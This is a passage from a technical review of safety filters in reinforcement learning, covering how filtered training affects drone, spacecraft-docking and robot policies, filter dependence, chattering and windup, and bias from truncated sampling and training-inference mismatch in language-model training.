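The filtered policies broke none of these constraints. Their return was clearly lower only on the two tasks where plain SAC broke the constraints most often, so part of plain SAC's advantage may come from unsafe behavior. If wrong credit had seriously damaged learning, the filtered policies should have done clearly worse on the 3D quadrotor too. The results agree with the theorem by Oh and colleagues that a permissive filter does not lower the best return a safe policy can achieve, though these filters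 were only approximate.

### Faster learning on a drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues examined the final return and the number of steps needed to reach it. Before the real flights, they simulated the Crazyflie drone with twelve state variables and a policy that set each rotor's thrust. The drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, and the maximum return was 250. They trained the policy with PPO and recorded the actions it proposed.

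The full method made three changes to training. It filtered the actions, added a correction penalty, and began each episode from a state that the filter could keep safe. The comparison policies trained without a filter and received a fixed penalty for each constraint violation. Every policy in the table flew with the filter during testing.

| Training | Penalty weight | Return | Abruptness of the commands |
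|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, cost for violations | 0 | 200.2 | 16.4 |
| No filter, cost for violations | 0.01 | 208.3 | 10.0 |
| No filter, cost for violations | 0.1 | 210.3 | 4.7 |
| No filter, cost for violations | 1 | 199.1 | 3.2 |
| Full method | 0.1 | 212.6 | 9.4 |
| Full method | 1 | 214.1 | 7.5 |
| Full method | 10 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Full method | 100 | 202.4 | 3.0 |

The best filtered policy had a 7% higher return than the policy with no penalty for violations, but less than 2% higher than the best unfiltered policy. The returns had a standard deviation of about 14, so the smaller difference is weak evidence of an improvement. The reduction in violations is much clearer. Unfiltered policies broke a constraint on 67 to 83% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% for the full method.

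Policies trained with filtered actions and safe starts reached 80% of their final return ten times faster than those trained the standard way, and passed a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps. A filter can speed up learning by keeping the policy out of states where nothing useful happens, such as after a crash. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that safe starts alone considerably improved convergence, so the filter accounts for only part of the speedup.

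Each step of the full method took about five times as long as a step of standard training, because the filter solves an optimization problem at every step. Passing a return of 200 with the full method would therefore take about twice as much computing time, despite needing fewer steps. If the steps come from a physical machine, saving them may well be worth the extra computation.

The policies for the real flights were trained in a more detailed simulator. Each policy made five flights, flying the figure-eight twice in 15 seconds each time. The full method increased the return by up to 20% over the policy with no penalty for violations, and made the commands up to 35% less abrupt. Compared with a policy with a violation penalty of 1, its return was at most 1.5% higher and its commands were 7% more abrupt.

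The tests on the real drone thus confirm that a policy trained on recorded proposals can work well with its filter. They offer little evidence that training with a filter beats a well-chosen penalty for violations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the difference was small because the task was simpler and the policy trained with the penalty was cautious.

### When the penalty does harm

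In theory, a correction penalty need not lower the best return a deterministic policy can achieve. But in the experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, its effect depended strongly on the task, the algorithm and the penalty's weight. The table gives the average return with the filter in the environment.

| Algorithm and task | No penalty | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −29.3 | −23.3 | −45.5 |
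| TD3, quadrotor | −49.4 | −49.8 | −43.8 | −43.3 | −42.8 |
| TD3, navigation | −34.2 | −34.2 | −32.7 | −39.1 | −48.1 |
| TD3, energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −20.0 | −23.1 | −20.9 |
| A2C, pendulum | −177.1 | −32.9 | −24.6 | −114.2 | −156.4 |
| A2C, quadrotor | −66.1 | −50.5 | −52.8 | −50.3 | −51.5 |
| A2C, navigation | −19.5 | −22.0 | −41.3 | −50.2 | −56.1 |
| A2C, energy | −14.1 | −14.1 | −13.9 | −13.7 | −13.4 |

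TD3 on the pendulum is the clearest case of excessive caution. Even without a penalty, the trained policy needed only 0.01 corrections per episode. A penalty weight of 2 reduced this to zero but made the return about four times worse. On the energy task, a weight of 1 similarly eliminated about 17 corrections per episode but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1.

Exploration is a likely reason. Suppose a policy samples one action component with standard deviation $\sigma$ around a mean that lies $k$ standard deviations inside a safety boundary. Its expected penalty at each step is

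$$w\sigma^2\left[(1 + k^2)\left(1 - \Phi(k)\right) - k\,\varphi(k)\right],$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. With $w\sigma^2 = 1$, the cost is 0.5 at the boundary, 0.075 one standard deviation inside it and 0.006 two standard deviations inside it. The policy therefore gains by keeping its distance from the boundary, even if the best action is there. The critic also passes these costs back to earlier states, which adds to the caution.

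The distance loss has no such effect, because it depends only on the policy's mean action and is zero throughout the safe set. It resembles the anti-windup penalty that Williams and colleagues used for the space shuttle. On the pendulum, the distance loss gave returns between −7.1 and −8.8 at every weight, with both TD3 and A2C. But it helped A2C little on the quadrotor, where the reward penalty worked better at every weight.

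In navigation, a penalty weight of 0.1 lowered A2C's return only from −19.5 to −22.0, but larger weights lowered it much more. The number of corrections also rose, from 57 per episode without a penalty to 100 at weights of 1 and 2. This is possible because a squared penalty depends more on the size of corrections than on their number. A hundred corrections of 0.01 add up to the same penalty as one of 0.1. The corrections may have become smaller, but the policy did not become less reliant on the filter.

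The best navigation result in the study came from A2C without any penalty, even though the filter corrected more than half as many actions as under the heaviest penalty. Where the shortest safe path runs along obstacles, letting the filter make the final adjustment can be a good strategy. Markgraf and colleagues suggest that penalties work best when safety and performance goals align. The pendulum result does not fit this neatly, because the two goals align there and the reward penalty still hurt TD3.

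Penalty weights from different studies are not directly comparable. The pendulum's action ranges from −8 to 8. With a weight of 2, a correction of 1 reduces the reward by 2, as much as the pendulum loses by leaning 81 degrees for one step. Kushwaha and Biron divide the correction by half the action range, so with their weight of 0.3 the same correction would reduce the reward by 0.005. Scaling the correction makes a weight easier to transfer to another machine, but it does not account for differences in the size of the task reward.

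On the drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues could raise the weight from 0.1 to 100 and lose only about 5% of the return, while the commands became much smoother. That loss may be worthwhile for a machine that wears out under abrupt commands. But on the pendulum, varying the weight over the same range could ruin training.

The form of the penalty also matters. A fixed penalty for every correction makes unsafe proposals less attractive, but it penalizes them all equally. The critic's estimates are therefore flat far outside the safe set, and the policy gets no signal about which way to move until exploration happens to reach a safe action. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction provides that signal everywhere. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such penalties often outperformed fixed ones, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results by penalizing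 the squared correction.

Penalizing unsafe proposals directly in the policy's loss may add little when the reward already includes a penalty. Kushwaha and Biron used both, and when they removed the loss term, SAC stayed about as safe and had a similar or higher return on every task.

### Which action to record

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record a corrected step. Suppose the drone's filter cuts a roll command from 0.40 to 0.25 radians, the reward is 0.61, and the correction penalty has a weight of 1.

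| Choice | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Proposed action with penalty | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Executed action | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.40 and 0.25 | 0.59 and 0.61 |

Recording both the proposed and the executed action lets an off-policy critic directly compare a proposal that the filter corrected with an action that would have needed no correction. If the filter changes 0.40 to 0.25, the critic can learn that 0.25 is better before the policy proposes it. Krasowski and colleagues expect on-policy learning to work better with recorded proposals and off-policy learning with recorded executed actions.

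One study tested five learning algorithms on a pendulum and a quadrotor. Adding a penalty whenever the filter intervened improved training. This result favors recording the proposed action with a penalty rather than without one.

They also found that replacing unsafe actions worked better on average than projecting them. This is surprising if aliasing is the main obstacle, because replacement removes even more information. If the filter substitutes a random safe action, every unsafe proposal in a given state has the same expected result. But replacement can also penalize unsafe proposals. Suppose the safe range is −1 to 1 and the reward equals the executed action. Projection turns a proposal of 3 into 1, the best safe action, so the policy loses nothing by proposing 3. Random replacement gives an average reward of 0, so the policy does better by proposing 1. Random replacement also gives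 the policy experience with actions throughout the safe set, while projection repeatedly executes actions on the boundary.

In 2023, Kasaura and colleagues benchmarked several ways of handling action constraints in robot control, including filters in the environment and in the policy. According to Markgraf and colleagues, the benchmark covered deterministic policies with fixed constraints. Its findings may therefore not apply to a safe set that changes with the state, or to algorithms like PPO that sample their actions.

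Kushwaha and Biron ran the most direct test of which action to record. They kept SAC, the filter and the correction penalty unchanged, but trained the critic on executed actions instead of proposed ones. The policy still used this critic to rate its proposed actions, including those the filter would change.

On seven of eight tasks, training the critic on executed actions gave about the same results as training it on proposed actions. On CartPole tracking, one of five runs with the executed-action critic stalled at a return of 31 and broke a constraint in 92% of its episodes, despite the penalty. No run with the proposed-action critic and the penalty stalled, but if the two critics were equally prone to stalling, a single stall would occur with the executed-action critic half the time. A stronger reason not to record executed actions here is that training was about six times slower, because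 the critic's targets required a filter calculation for every next action.

The case for recording the proposed action in on-policy algorithms is strong but mainly theoretical. Work by Fujita and Maeda and by Gros and colleagues showed that pairing the reward with the proposed action's log-probability gives an unbiased gradient. The successful PPO and A2C runs described here used that pairing, but none of these comparisons included a version that used the executed action instead.

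For off-policy algorithms whose filter will stay in place, the evidence moderately favors recording the proposed action with a small penalty that grows with the size of the correction. This method is simple and takes little computation, and the resulting policies performed about as well as those trained with an executed-action critic. It does not always give the highest return, because with enough computing time, TD3 with the filter in the policy and a suitable remedy did better than any version with the filter in the environment on three of the four tasks that Markgraf and colleagues tried.

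The evidence on reliability is still limited. A method that stalls in one run out of ten would complete all ten CartPole runs without stalling about 35% of the time. Thirty runs would reduce that chance to about 4%.

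## What happens when the filter is removed or the policy meets it for the first time

A policy may lose the filter it trained with, or meet a filter for the first time in deployment. Either way, it has to control a system that differs from the one it trained on.

### Filter dependence in spacecraft docking

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, ten for each of 88 set-ups, then tested them with the filter on and off. One task was to keep a pendulum upright. In the others, set in two or three dimensions, a spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 meters from its target and had to come within 20 meters at less than 0.2 meters per second. The filter enforced a speed limit that tightened as the craft approached.

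The experiments used PPO and SAC with four filters, two that override actions and two that project them. Each type had an explicit version, with a formula for the safe set, and an implicit version, which simulated a backup controller to check that it could still keep the craft safe.

Hamilton and colleagues compared five ways of training a policy. Two used no filter, and one of these added a penalty for breaking a limit. The other three used a filter, either alone, with a penalty for each intervention, or with the executed action in the record. The researchers conclude that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence on it. Of ten policies trained in the same way but with different random seeds, some became dependent and others did not.

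The table shows results for PPO with the proposed action recorded. Each success column gives the share of successful dockings, first with the filter on and then with it off. The other columns give the average number of steps per flight that exceeded the speed limit with the filter off.

| Task and filter | Success, no penalty | Steps too fast | Success, with penalty | Steps too fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
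| 2D, explicit override | 85%, 83% | 155 | 88%, 89% | 1.2 |
| 2D, explicit projection | 96%, 23% | 127 | 93%, 80% | 153 |
| 2D, implicit override | 92%, 34% | 148 | 73%, 46% | 148 |
| 2D, implicit projection | 96%, 19% | 115 | 95%, 77% | 156 |
| 3D, explicit override | 60%, 55% | 134 | 94%, 93% | 1.0 |
| 3D, explicit projection | 68%, 54% | 133 | 89%, 89% | 6.0 |
| 3D, implicit override | 50%, 44% | 152 | 89%, 92% | 1.2 |
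| 3D, implicit projection | 3%, 0% | 90 | 3%, 0% | 78 |

Without a penalty, every group flew too fast for at least about two thirds of each flight once the filter was off. This speeding may not show up in success rates. The first group docked almost as often without the filter, but it broke the speed limit for 155 steps on the way.

The penalty made four groups safe or nearly safe without the filter and left the other four unsafe. One likely reason is that the penalty was small. Each intervention reduced the reward by 0.001, while each step above the speed limit reduced it by at least 0.1 and a successful docking added 1. In two dimensions, the penalized policies with a projection filter triggered it about 200 times per flight, for a total penalty of 0.2. They docked in about 500 steps, compared with about 700 for penalized policies that learned to keep to the limit. Because later rewards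 counted for less, flying fast and relying on the filter to slow down may have earned more reward overall. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size to future work.

A gap between filter-on and filter-off results does not prove that training with the filter caused it. In two dimensions, policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty docked 73% of the time with the implicit override on and 27% with it off. These policies could not have learned to rely on the filter, so the gap arose because the filter helped them dock.

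Comparing filter-off behavior with that of policies that never had a filter is more informative. Policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty broke the speed limit for 126 to 175 steps per flight, much like those trained with only a filter. Policies trained with a penalty for violations and no filter broke it for about one step. In these experiments, training with a filter mostly failed to produce safe behavior, but it did not make policies less safe than plain training did. This fits Hamilton and colleagues' conclusion that a good reward matters more than safe exploration.

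The paper also concludes that the explicit override is the best filter for training, but this is less certain. It repeated the set-up without filter or penalty for each filter type, and in two dimensions that set-up's success rate with the filter off ranged from 20% to 47%, so differences of that size between filters could be chance.

### Recording the corrected action

PPO produced very poor policies when given the executed action. On the docking tasks, they succeeded at most 3% of the time with the filter on and never with it off. On the pendulum, the filter intervened in 28 of 200 steps, and without it the pendulum fell after an average of 65 steps.

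Hamilton and colleagues suspect that frequent interventions near the safety boundary left the policy too little room to explore. Another plausible cause is the bias calculated earlier for a clipped Gaussian, which can push the policy's mean further past the limit when rewards are low. The size of the corrections fits this explanation. With the explicit override in two dimensions, the average correction was 12.8, compared with 0.9 when the learner recorded proposed actions. Each thrust component had limits of −1 and 1, so two permitted actions can differ by at most 2.8, and the proposals must have been far outside the limits.

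SAC did not have this problem on the pendulum, where policies trained on executed actions scored about 984.5 out of 1,000 with or without the filter. SAC's tanh output layer kept proposals within the limits. SAC rarely docked the spacecraft under any set-up, so the docking results only weakly support Hamilton and colleagues' finding that dependence is less common with SAC than with PPO.

### Drones and other robots without their filters

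The simulated drone of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues is the clearest case of a policy depending on its filter. The returns below exclude all penalties, so they measure only how well the drone followed its path.

| Training | Penalty weight | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, cost for violations | 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, cost for violations | 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 |
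| No filter, cost for violations | 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter, cost for violations | 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Filter and correction penalty | 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter and correction penalty | 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter and correction penalty | 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter and correction penalty | 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the policy had the highest return of all with its filter but lost 85% of that return when the filter was removed. With a weight of 10, removing the filter did not change the average return, but returns varied much more between runs. The right penalty therefore depends on whether the filter will stay. Removing the filter was unsafe even with the heaviest penalty, because every group still broke constraints without it.

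Kushwaha and Biron trained SAC through a Koopman filter with a correction penalty, then switched the filter off. On the quadrotor tasks, this training had taught the policies to be mostly safe without the filter. They broke a protected constraint in an average of at most 2.1% of episodes on each task, and the worst policy did so in 4.0%. Plain SAC was unsafe in 39% of episodes on the hardest of these tasks, 2D tracking.

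Training with the filter taught safe behavior less completely on CartPole. Without the filter, 30% of balancing episodes and 15% of tracking episodes were unsafe, compared with 32% and 58% for plain SAC. Of the walking and running robots, only the running robot showed dependence on the filter, with unsafe episodes rising from 28% to 84% when it was removed. On the walking robot, 80% of episodes were unsafe with or without the filter. An episode counts as unsafe after a single violation, and the filter's model of this robot was poor.

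PPO policies trained with the same filter relied on it more. In 2D tracking, 7% of their episodes were unsafe with the filter and 37% without it. In 3D hovering, the rates were 3% with the filter and 24% without it.

### Training a policy to do without its filter

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021) designed a method for policies that will lose their filter, called SAILR, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. It starts from a backup policy $\mu$ that is already reasonably safe. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the discounted probability of a future failure if the policy takes action $a$ now and the backup acts from then on. The filter intervenes if

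$$\bar Q(s,a) - \bar Q(s,\mu) > \eta,$$

that is, if the proposed action would raise this probability by more than a threshold $\eta$.

The training data records each filter intervention as the end of the episode, with a negative reward. The policy therefore never receives the rewards that follow an intervention, so it cannot gain by relying on the filter to stop it. Any standard algorithm can train on this data.

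The method also limits how unsafe the policy can be without the filter. Suppose that the estimates are exact and the finished policy never triggers the rule. Each of its actions then adds at most $\eta$ to the failure probability, and the discounted sum of these additions is at most

$$\eta + \gamma\eta + \gamma^2\eta + \dots = \frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.001$, the policy's discounted failure probability exceeds the backup's by at most 0.1. With $\eta = 0.01$, the limit rises to 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Errors in the estimates and imperfect training loosen the bound further.

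Recovery RL (Thananjeyan and colleagues, 2021) also learns to estimate the risk of a future violation, and gives control to a separate recovery policy when the risk is too high. It stores the task policy's proposed action with the result of the recovery, so the task policy can learn what happens after a risky proposal. But if the recovery leads to a good result, the risky proposal gets the credit. That credit is correct as long as the recovery policy stays, which is how the method is meant to run, but it does not prepare the task policy to work alone.

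### How errors compound

The best-known result on compounding errors comes from imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell consider a policy that makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and a task lasts $T$ steps. The policy's expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

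$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. The square appears because one mistake can take the policy to states that the expert never visited, where nothing in its training tells it what to do. It may then pay the full cost at every remaining step.

Suppose the policy errs once in a thousand steps and never recovers from an error. Over 100 steps, its expected extra cost is 4.9, within the bound of 10. Over 200 steps it is 18.8, almost four times as much. If the policy instead recovered within five steps of each error, the extra cost would be about 0.5 over 100 steps and 1 over 200.

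A filter's corrections can play the same role as mistakes. Let $d_t$ be the distance from the path the policy would have followed, and let each correction add $c$:

$$d_{t+1} = \lambda d_t + c.$$

If the policy steers back toward its path, $\lambda$ is below 1. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and a correction of 0.1 at every step, the distance from the path levels off at 1. With $\lambda = 1.1$, it reaches 1.6 after ten steps and 5.7 after twenty. The same corrections can therefore be harmless or very harmful, depending on the policy and the system.

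Kushwaha and Biron illustrated this with a different silent change, delaying every action by one step so that the system always executed the previous one. No filtered SAC episode broke a protected constraint on any quadrotor task. On CartPole, where the pole falls over if left alone, 93% of balancing episodes and 100% of tracking episodes broke one, even when the filter used an accurate physical model.

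### Filters added only at deployment

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, added filters to diffusion policies, which generate a short sequence of actions by gradually refining random noise. The policies had learned three simulated robot-arm tasks from 200 human demonstrations each. In the tests, the arm also had to avoid a ball moving across the tabletop. The table gives success rates over 100 attempts per task.

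| Set-up | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Braking along the path, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| Braking along the path, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

The control barrier function pushed the arm off its intended path to avoid the ball, while the other filters only slowed or stopped the arm along that path. Braking works well here partly because the policy receives camera images and joint angles but no velocities. Those inputs are the same whether the arm has stopped at a point or is moving through it, so stopping does not create an unfamiliar state for the policy.

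Römer and colleagues plausibly attribute the low success of the control barrier function to unfamiliar states. But a filter that keeps pushing the arm away from the ball could also prevent it from reaching the object, even if every state were familiar to the policy. The success rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Much of the remaining loss with braking may be unrelated to safety, because an unsafe version that apparently used the same motion planner with the checks off averaged 70% success.

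A filter's effect also seems to depend on how the policy was trained. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a filter that uses a learned model to predict danger from camera images. The filter reduced the failures of a weak imitation policy and rarely overrode a strong one.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that a filter of this kind lowered the failure rate of DreamerV3, a policy trained by trial and error, from 41% to 30%, but raised that of a diffusion policy trained on 200 safe demonstrations from 44% to 51%. One possible reason is that trial and error had taken DreamerV3 to many more states, including bad ones, so it had learned how to continue from them.

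The same study tested a filter that also treats states as dangerous when its model's predictions about them are uncertain. This filter cut the diffusion policy's failures to 15%, so a filter can stop errors from growing if it keeps the policy in familiar states. But it changed 38% of the actions, compared with 9% for the simpler filter, and the share of unfinished runs rose from 4% to 28%.

Adding a filter to policies trained by reinforcement learning often reduces their return only slightly. Kushwaha and Biron added their filter to plain SAC policies and adjusted its safety margin until a statistical test showed that at most 5% of episodes were unsafe. Among the policies that passed the test, the average return fell from 138 to 133 on CartPole and stayed at 219 on the quadrotors. But it fell from 7,267 to 543 on the walking and running robots, mainly because the unfiltered policies had been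 breaking the speed limit.

In the drone study, adding a filter to policies trained without one lowered the return by 4 to 10%. Some loss was unavoidable here too, because the permitted area was 5% smaller than the path. Neither study shows errors growing without limit once the filter is on.

### Chattering and deadlock

A filter can also trap a policy in a deadlock near a boundary. Suppose a robot moves along a line with a limit at 1, and its policy always proposes a step of 0.3 toward a goal beyond the limit. At 0.9, that step would be unsafe, so a projection filter shortens it to 0.1 and the robot lands at 1. From then on, the policy receives the same observation and proposes the same action at every step, the filter blocks it, and the robot stays there forever.

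If the filter instead replaces the unsafe step with a step of 0.3 backward, the robot returns to 0.6. The policy's proposed step is safe there, so the robot moves to 0.9 and the cycle repeats, which is called chattering. The error doesn't grow in either case, and both can happen even if the policy has learned nothing wrong.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, measured chattering on a real Crazyflie drone flown by a linear controller with no learned parts. The target swung 1.5 meters to either side, but the filter had to keep the drone within 0.75 meters. Their measure of how abruptly the commands changed rose from 2.59 without a filter to 30.26 with a standard one, and the drone swung back and forth by 16.3 centimeters near the boundary.

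The standard filter minimizes only its current correction, so it lets the drone come very close to the limit and then has to correct hard. A filter that minimized its corrections over the next ten steps reduced the abruptness to 6.18 and the swing to 3.6 centimeters. It intervened earlier and more often, in 194 of 497 steps instead of 76, but its largest correction was about a third smaller. To look ahead, the filter has to simulate the controller, which is not possible when a person is steering.

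The team saw the same effect in simulation with PPO and SAC policies on CartPole. The filter's model was almost perfect there, so chattering does not require model errors.

Deadlock is harder to identify in published results. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, simulated a car whose shortest route to its goal led through a forbidden area. With their filter, the car was safe in every episode, but its average return was 7.1, compared with 46.4 for an unfiltered policy that was almost never safe. They warn that conflict between the task and safety can cause deadlocks, but they do not count them, and a longer route around the area would also lower the return.

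The filter was also tested on four policies that had not trained with it. It kept three of them safe in every episode, including one that acted at random, and kept the fourth, a PPO policy, safe in 98.8% of episodes. This comparison covers only safety, so a car stuck in a deadlock would count as safe.

A filter can also override a policy completely. In Hamilton and colleagues' 3D docking task, policies trained with a penalty for violations and no filter docked 80% of the time when run without one. When the implicit projection filter was first switched on, it changed every action they proposed, and only 3% of flights succeeded. Policies trained with this filter did no better. With the filter on, three different ways of training gave exactly the same average return, which suggests that the policies no longer influenced the flight.

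### Policies with memory

Windup theory predicts more trouble for policies with memory. The filter-off experiments on docking cannot test this, because Hamilton and colleagues used feedforward networks, which have no memory, and gave them the full state at every step.

A simple form of memory is to give the policy its own last action as an input. Suppose it has learned to adjust that action in proportion to the current error $e$:

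$$a_t = m_{t-1} + 0.5\,e_t,$$

where $m_{t-1}$ is the remembered action. The limit is 1, the policy starts there, and the error stays at 1 for ten steps before it changes to −0.5.

If the policy remembers its proposed action, it winds up, and the proposal climbs to 6. After the error changes sign, the proposal falls by 0.25 per step, so it takes 20 steps to get back to the limit. If a policy with the same rule remembers the executed action instead, it doesn't wind up. Its proposal never exceeds 1.5, and the first proposal after the change is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, already inside the limit.

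A trained network need not follow this rule, but robot policies often output changes in position rather than positions, so it matters which starting position the changes are added to. Römer and colleagues' policy outputs changes in joint angles. Each time the policy produces a new sequence of actions, their controller adds these changes to the measured joint angles, so motion that the filter has blocked does not build up in the next command.

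DreamerV3 does have memory, an internal state that it updates from each new observation and its last action. The filter that lowered its failure rate from 41% to 30% evidently did not ruin that memory. But this is evidence against windup only if the memory received the proposed action, because giving it the executed action is already the classical remedy for windup.

Researchers could test for windup directly by holding a recurrent policy at a hidden limit for 10, 50 or 200 steps, then changing the target and measuring how long the policy takes to respond. If windup occurs, the delay should grow with the time spent at the limit. They could repeat the test with the executed action as an extra input, and with a feedforward policy. They would also have to vary whether the limit was present in training, because a recurrent network trained with it may have learned to recognize it from the difference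 between its last action and the motion that followed.

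## Language models whose output is altered

A language model is also a policy. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. When the model works as an agent, its actions also include tool calls, such as a command to run a program.

Software outside a language model can change the model's output. A sampler can rule out tokens before it draws one, a developer can write part of the reply, and the program that carries out a tool call can run something other than what the model wrote.

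Unlike the drone's network, a language model reads its own past output. If a filter changes a token, the model reads the changed token, but if the filter changes a tool call, the transcript usually keeps the call the model proposed, next to the result of whatever ran instead.

| Alteration | What the model reads afterward | What it isn't told |
|---|---|---|
| Sampler removes some tokens | The executed token | Which tokens the sampler removed |
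| Someone edits or writes part of the reply | The edited text | That the text is not its own |
| A tool call changes on its way | The proposed call and the result of the executed one | The executed call |

### Truncated sampling

Most samplers leave out unlikely tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens, *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches $p$, and *ε-sampling* keeps those whose probability exceeds a threshold (*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines all three). The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

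Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the sampler removes the third. It now draws the others with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The model computes its probabilities $p$ from raw scores called logits, and these are what a policy-gradient update changes. If the sampler draws token $a$ and the reward is $r$, the logit of token $i$ changes in proportion to

$$r\left(\mathbf{1}_{i=a} - p_i\right),$$

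where $\mathbf{1}_{i=a}$ is 1 for the drawn token and 0 for the others. Let $q$ be the distribution that the sampler really uses. With a constant reward of 1, the average change is

$$q - p = (0.667,\ 0.333,\ 0) - (0.6,\ 0.3,\ 0.1) = (+0.067,\ +0.033,\ -0.1).$$

A constant reward gives no information about which token is better, yet the update favors two of them over the third. With a reward of −1, the signs flip, and training raises the probability of the third token, which the sampler never drew. After about 25 updates of size 0.1, that probability would have risen from 0.1 to 0.15, perhaps enough for the sampler to start drawing the token.

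The cause is the same mismatch that biases a clipped Gaussian. The record contains the executed action, but the formula uses the proposal's probabilities. Recomputing the probabilities under the same mask replaces $p$ with $q$, which makes the average change zero.

A baseline removes only part of the bias. Many labs train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to a question and takes each answer's reward minus the group's average as its advantage. If all the answers are equally long, the bias cancels at the first token, because the answers share the same state there and their advantages add up to zero. Once the answers diverge, the advantages at a given state may no longer average zero. At a state where they average 0.5, the bias is half as large as in the example, so the third logit still falls by 0.05.

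According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight Chinese model, truncation during sampling violates the principles of importance sampling and destabilizes training. The report's remedy, called Keep Sampling Mask, stores the sampler's mask at every position and applies it to the current policy during training.

Importance sampling weights each sample by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the sampler. In the example, this ratio is 0.9 for both remaining tokens. The weights barely help because the third token never appears in the data, so there are no samples of it to reweight.

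| Calculation in training | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | +0.067 | +0.033 | −0.10 |
| Full probabilities with importance weights | +0.06 | +0.03 | −0.09 |
| Probabilities recomputed under the mask | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DeepSeek found that top-p sampling with stored masks kept the model's language consistent during training, but gives no figures for this. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) described a similar practice earlier. Its NLPO algorithm masks tokens using a copy of the policy that is updated only at intervals. The drawback of this correction is that a masked token gets no gradient, so if it was the best choice, the model cannot learn that from this state while the mask stays in place.

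A grammar constraint is also a mask. It guarantees valid output in a data format such as JSON by removing every token that would make the text invalid. The same correction applies if the model trains under the constraint. Even without training, a grammar mask can distort whole texts, because it checks only whether the next token could still lead to a valid text.

Suppose a model starts a text with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of its continuations after A are valid, while all of its continuations after B are valid. If the model wrote without the mask and someone discarded the invalid texts, A would begin $0.009/(0.009 + 0.1)$, or about 8%, of the remaining texts. With the mask, A begins 90% of the texts, and these all continue in ways the model would have produced only 1% of the time after A. The output is valid, but the model is now in states it would rarely have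 reached without the mask, and errors could start to compound there.

### When sampling and training software disagree

The two sets of probabilities can differ even if the sampler removes nothing. Labs usually generate text with one program, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP. Given identical weights, the two produce slightly different probabilities. Data that looks on-policy is therefore off-policy, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. That paper splits a token's importance ratio into two factors:

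$$\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\theta)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(\theta_{\text{old}})} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\theta)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(\theta_{\text{old}})}}_{\text{update ratio}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(\theta_{\text{old}})}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(\theta_{\text{old}})}}_{\text{mismatch ratio}}$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ stands for the weights at the time of sampling. PPO's usual clipping applies to the update ratio. The mismatch ratio corrects for the sampler's choice of the next token, but not for the sampler having also produced the text before it. Small differences can compound over that text. If the sampler made every token of a 1,000-token answer 0.1% more likely than the training program did, the whole answer would be 2.7 times as likely.

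The cleanest way to measure the harm is to train without any mismatch. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) did this with a system called VeXact and found that the mismatch alone can destabilize training in a wide range of setups. Carefully chosen combinations of existing corrections came close to VeXact's performance.

One of these corrections, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's update by a capped importance ratio. Another, score centering, subtracts the average log-probability gradient under the sampler at each position. In the three-token example, that average equals the bias of +0.067, +0.033 and −0.1, so subtracting it leaves zero, as the recomputed mask does.

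*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training worked best with score centering alone when the sampler was quantized, meaning that it stored its numbers in fewer bits. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering alone did worse, and training also needed importance sampling.

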